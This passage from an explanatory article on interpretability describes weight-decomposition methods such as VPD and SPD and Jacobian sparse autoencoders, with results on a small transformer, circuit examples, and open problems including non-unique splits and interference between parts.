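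Ablating unimportant parts in many combinations also prevents a decomposition from memorising its data. We could invent one part for every training input, which reproduces the model's output on that input alone, and a final part that makes the total equal the original weights. Keeping only the important part for each input would always give the right output, but the parts would just be a lookup table. The output would go wrong if some of the other parts were left partly switched on. A decomposition that passes this test also lets us combine explanations, because the parts needed for one sentence plus those needed for another should still give the right output on both.

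#### The full objective

VPD trains the parts to minimise a weighted sum of five terms:

- the error under adversarial masks
- the error under random masks
- the total importance of all the parts
- a penalty on parts that are important too often
- the size of the remainder, which is whatever the parts leave out of the original matrix.

The remainder always has an importance of zero, so the other parts have to work without it.

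The penalty on frequent use is there because a rank-one part isn't always simple. If two parts write the same direction but read different ones, their sum still has rank one, so a single part could do two unrelated jobs. When importances are 0 or 1, a part that is important on n tokens in a batch incurs a penalty proportional to

n log₂(1 + n).

One part that is important on six tokens incurs a penalty of about 16.8, while two parts that are each important on three tokens incur a total penalty of 12. This difference favors separating the jobs into different parts during training.

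### Decomposing a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the embeddings. They allowed up to 38,912 parts for its 24 weight matrices, and the trained decomposition used 9,972 of them. On an average token, 205 of the used parts (2.1%) had an importance above zero.

Writing out 205 parts takes at most about 790,000 numbers, which is less than 3% of the 28 million in the original matrices. But writing out all 9,972 parts takes between 15 million and 38 million, depending on which matrices they come from. The description is therefore sparse for each input, but not over all the text the model can handle.

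It is also imperfect. The original model's loss was 2.71 nats per token. With random masks it rose to 2.84, and with only the important parts switched on it rose to 2.94, about the loss the original model had reached 12% of the way through its training. The adversary did more damage, measured here by the KL divergence between the two models' predictions, which is zero if they are identical:

| Intervention | KL divergence |
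|---|---|
| Adversary, 20 steps | 0.83 |
| Adversary, 40 steps | 1.35 |
| Adversary, 80 steps | 3.84 |
| Adversary, 160 steps | 25.3 |
| Adversary, 320 steps | 40.2 |
| Setting every weight matrix to zero | 67.2 |

So removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts wrecks the model. Some of these failures may be the harmless kind described above, but Bushnaq and colleagues think a much more robust decomposition is possible.

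#### Six parts or 150?

The clearest evidence for the adversary comes from circuits for single predictions. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 58.6%. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the parts behind this prediction in two ways, once with all other parts simply removed and once with random and adversarial masks:

| | Removal only | With the adversary |
|---|---|---|
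| Parts in the circuit | 6 | 150 |
| Probability of "her" with only these parts | 89.5% | 100% |
| Probability under adversarial masks | below 0.05% | 44.3% |

The small circuit is easy to interpret. One path carries to the next token the information that the princess is female, and the other detects that "lost" is a verb that an object pronoun may follow. The same six parts also produce "her" after "The lady lost". They are among the most influential parts in the larger circuit, so this account isn't wrong, but it leaves out most of the computation. In particular, the six parts don't suppress other paths that would predict different words. Random masks were not enough to reveal this, since a search that used only random masks found 14 parts that also failed under adversarial masks.

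In a second example, the model gives ">" a probability of 54.7% after "<u,v". Removing certain parts of the second layer's attention output from the original model lowers this to 1.5%. Removing the same parts from a 158-part circuit, with everything outside the circuit absent, leaves the probability at almost 100%. Someone who tested only the isolated circuit would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't need these parts.

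Even the larger circuits seem incomplete, given the 44.3% for "her". 150 parts for one pronoun is also far more than the handful of connections that circuit diagrams usually contain.

#### Parts that span attention heads

Many of VPD's attention parts span more than one head. Bushnaq and colleagues calculated virtual weights between query parts and key parts, separately for each distance between tokens because the model uses rotary position embeddings. One pair had a strong positive weight at short distances in several heads. Ablating the query part of this pair sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that normally attend to them. Patching one head at a time would split this behaviour into several pieces.

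Researchers can also edit the parts, because they belong to the actual weight matrices. Bushnaq and colleagues took a part that responds to the first character of emoticons and changed the direction it writes, so that the model completed emoticons with "o", as in a surprised face. The edit worked, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples had fewer side effects. They chose the task because the model had parts devoted to emoticons, so the result doesn't show that most behaviours would be as easy to edit.

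### Looking for sparse derivatives instead

Another approach is to keep the layer whole and look for better coordinates for its inputs and outputs. The matrix at the start of this section has four nonzero entries in its original coordinates. If we measure both input and output along (1, 1) and (1, −1), it has only two, a 2 and a 4 on the diagonal.

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, extended this idea to MLP layers, which are nonlinear. They trained one sparse autoencoder on a layer's input and another on its output, with 32 features active at a time in each. The Jacobian is the table of derivatives J_ij, which give the change in output feature i per unit change in input feature j. Training minimises

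input error + output error + (λ/k²) Σ |J_ij|,

where the errors measure how badly the autoencoders reconstruct the activations, k is 32, and λ sets the price of large derivatives. With about 32,000 features on each side, the full table would have a billion entries per token. Only the 32 × 32 = 1,024 entries between active features can be nonzero, and a formula gives them all cheaply. Training a pair took 72 minutes on a small model, compared with 33 minutes for one ordinary autoencoder.

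In models with up to 410 million parameters, the penalty greatly reduced the number of large derivatives. A moderate λ made the reconstructions only slightly worse. A high λ damaged them, and almost all of the damage was on the output side.

A flexible enough method might find sparse derivatives in any network, so Farnik and colleagues repeated the experiment on transformers with random weights. The derivatives were less sparse there, and adding the penalty helped much less than in trained models. The sparse derivatives therefore seem to reflect something the models learned. This control matters because earlier work had found that ordinary sparse autoencoders get about the same interpretability scores on random transformers as on trained ones.

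A derivative describes only small changes, so it can miss effects such as saturation. To test larger changes, the researchers lowered active input features, whose median value was 2.5, by 1. For 97.7% of the pairs of features, the output changed by almost exactly the amount the derivative predicted. The remaining 2.3% include features that respond only above a threshold. Removing the input features completely would be a harder test.

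The method handles one MLP layer at a time, and its sparse description is of an approximation to that layer, because the autoencoders don't reconstruct the activations perfectly. VPD also covers attention, and its parts and remainder add up exactly to the original weights. But a Jacobian describes how a layer turns one set of features into another more directly than a list of important weights does.

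### Cost and settings

Rank-one parts made it possible to decompose a whole language model, but that model is about a hundredth the size of LLaMA-7B. VPD requires training the parts, a transformer that predicts their importances, and an adversary that needs extra passes through the model. Braun and colleagues point out that the alternatives may not need less compute, since explaining a whole model with sparse autoencoders would require training them on every layer and then working out the connections between them.

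SPD removed the need to choose k, but its results still depend on how strongly it penalizes importance. In the network with 100 functions, too weak a penalty left several parts active for one function, while too strong a penalty pushed importances well below 1 and made the outputs less accurate. VPD has a coefficient for each of its five terms, and Bushnaq and colleagues are not confident that they chose the best terms.

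### Is there only one way to split the weights?

The 2-by-2 identity matrix is the sum of a part that copies the first coordinate and a part that copies the second. It is also the sum of a projection onto (1, 1) and a projection onto (1, −1). If every input requires the whole matrix, the objective favours neither split, and only the sum is meaningful.

In the network with 100 functions, APD split the output matrix into about 100 parts, one per function. SPD found 50 rank-one parts that were always active together, which amounts to a single part of rank 50. The SPD researchers think APD was wrong because k was badly chosen. But SPD also produced roughly one part per function when they set the penalty on importance too high, so the result depended on the settings even in a network built for testing.

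There is some evidence that VPD's decomposition of the language model is stable. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available parts from half to four times the usual number, VPD always used between about 6,500 and 7,000 of them. Transcoders, by contrast, used nearly all the features they were given, splitting broad features into narrower ones. This is encouraging, although two decompositions could have the same number of parts and still divide the weights differently.

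### What if the weights don't add up?

All these methods assume that a network's weights are the sum of its mechanisms' weights. Mechanisms can share neurons without violating this assumption, since SPD separated 100 functions in the input weights even though they shared 50 neurons. But mechanisms could also share weights in a way that isn't a sum.

Suppose a unit multiplies its input by a weight and outputs the result, capped at 1. It should output 1 both when its input is 1, which requires a weight of at least 1, and when its input is 0.5, which requires a weight of at least 2. Separate networks for the two cases could use weights of 1 and 2, but a network that handles both needs only the larger weight, 2, rather than their sum, 3.

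A decomposition can still correctly describe this network as one part that is important in both situations. It can't recover two separate mechanisms, because the weights don't contain them as separate terms. If language models share many weights like this, their parts will be harder to interpret, or the model will need more of them at once. Success on toy networks is little evidence of how often this happens. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that it is a philosophical question whether a realistic network has "ground truth" mechanisms.

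### Interference between the parts

Splitting the weights doesn't remove interference from the connections between the parts. The parts still read from and write to overlapping directions, so a part can respond strongly to an input, and have large virtual weights to other parts, without affecting the output.

One query part in the language model responds to most linking verbs, such as "is" and "seems". It has strong virtual weights to two key parts, which respond to words such as "it" and "there". The query part usually matters in phrases like "there is" and "it seems". It responds just as clearly in "she is", but doesn't matter there because no matching key part responds. It can also interact strongly with an "it" in an earlier, unrelated sentence. Its response to a verb therefore isn't enough to show whether the model is using the query part.

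Bushnaq and colleagues filter out such cases by drawing connections only between parts that are important on the input. The strength of a connection is the later part's derivative with respect to the earlier one, multiplied by the earlier part's activation and importance. The graph shows roughly how much each part influences another on one prompt. But it doesn't contain the functions that turn one part's activity into another's, so the graph alone isn't enough to calculate the model's output.
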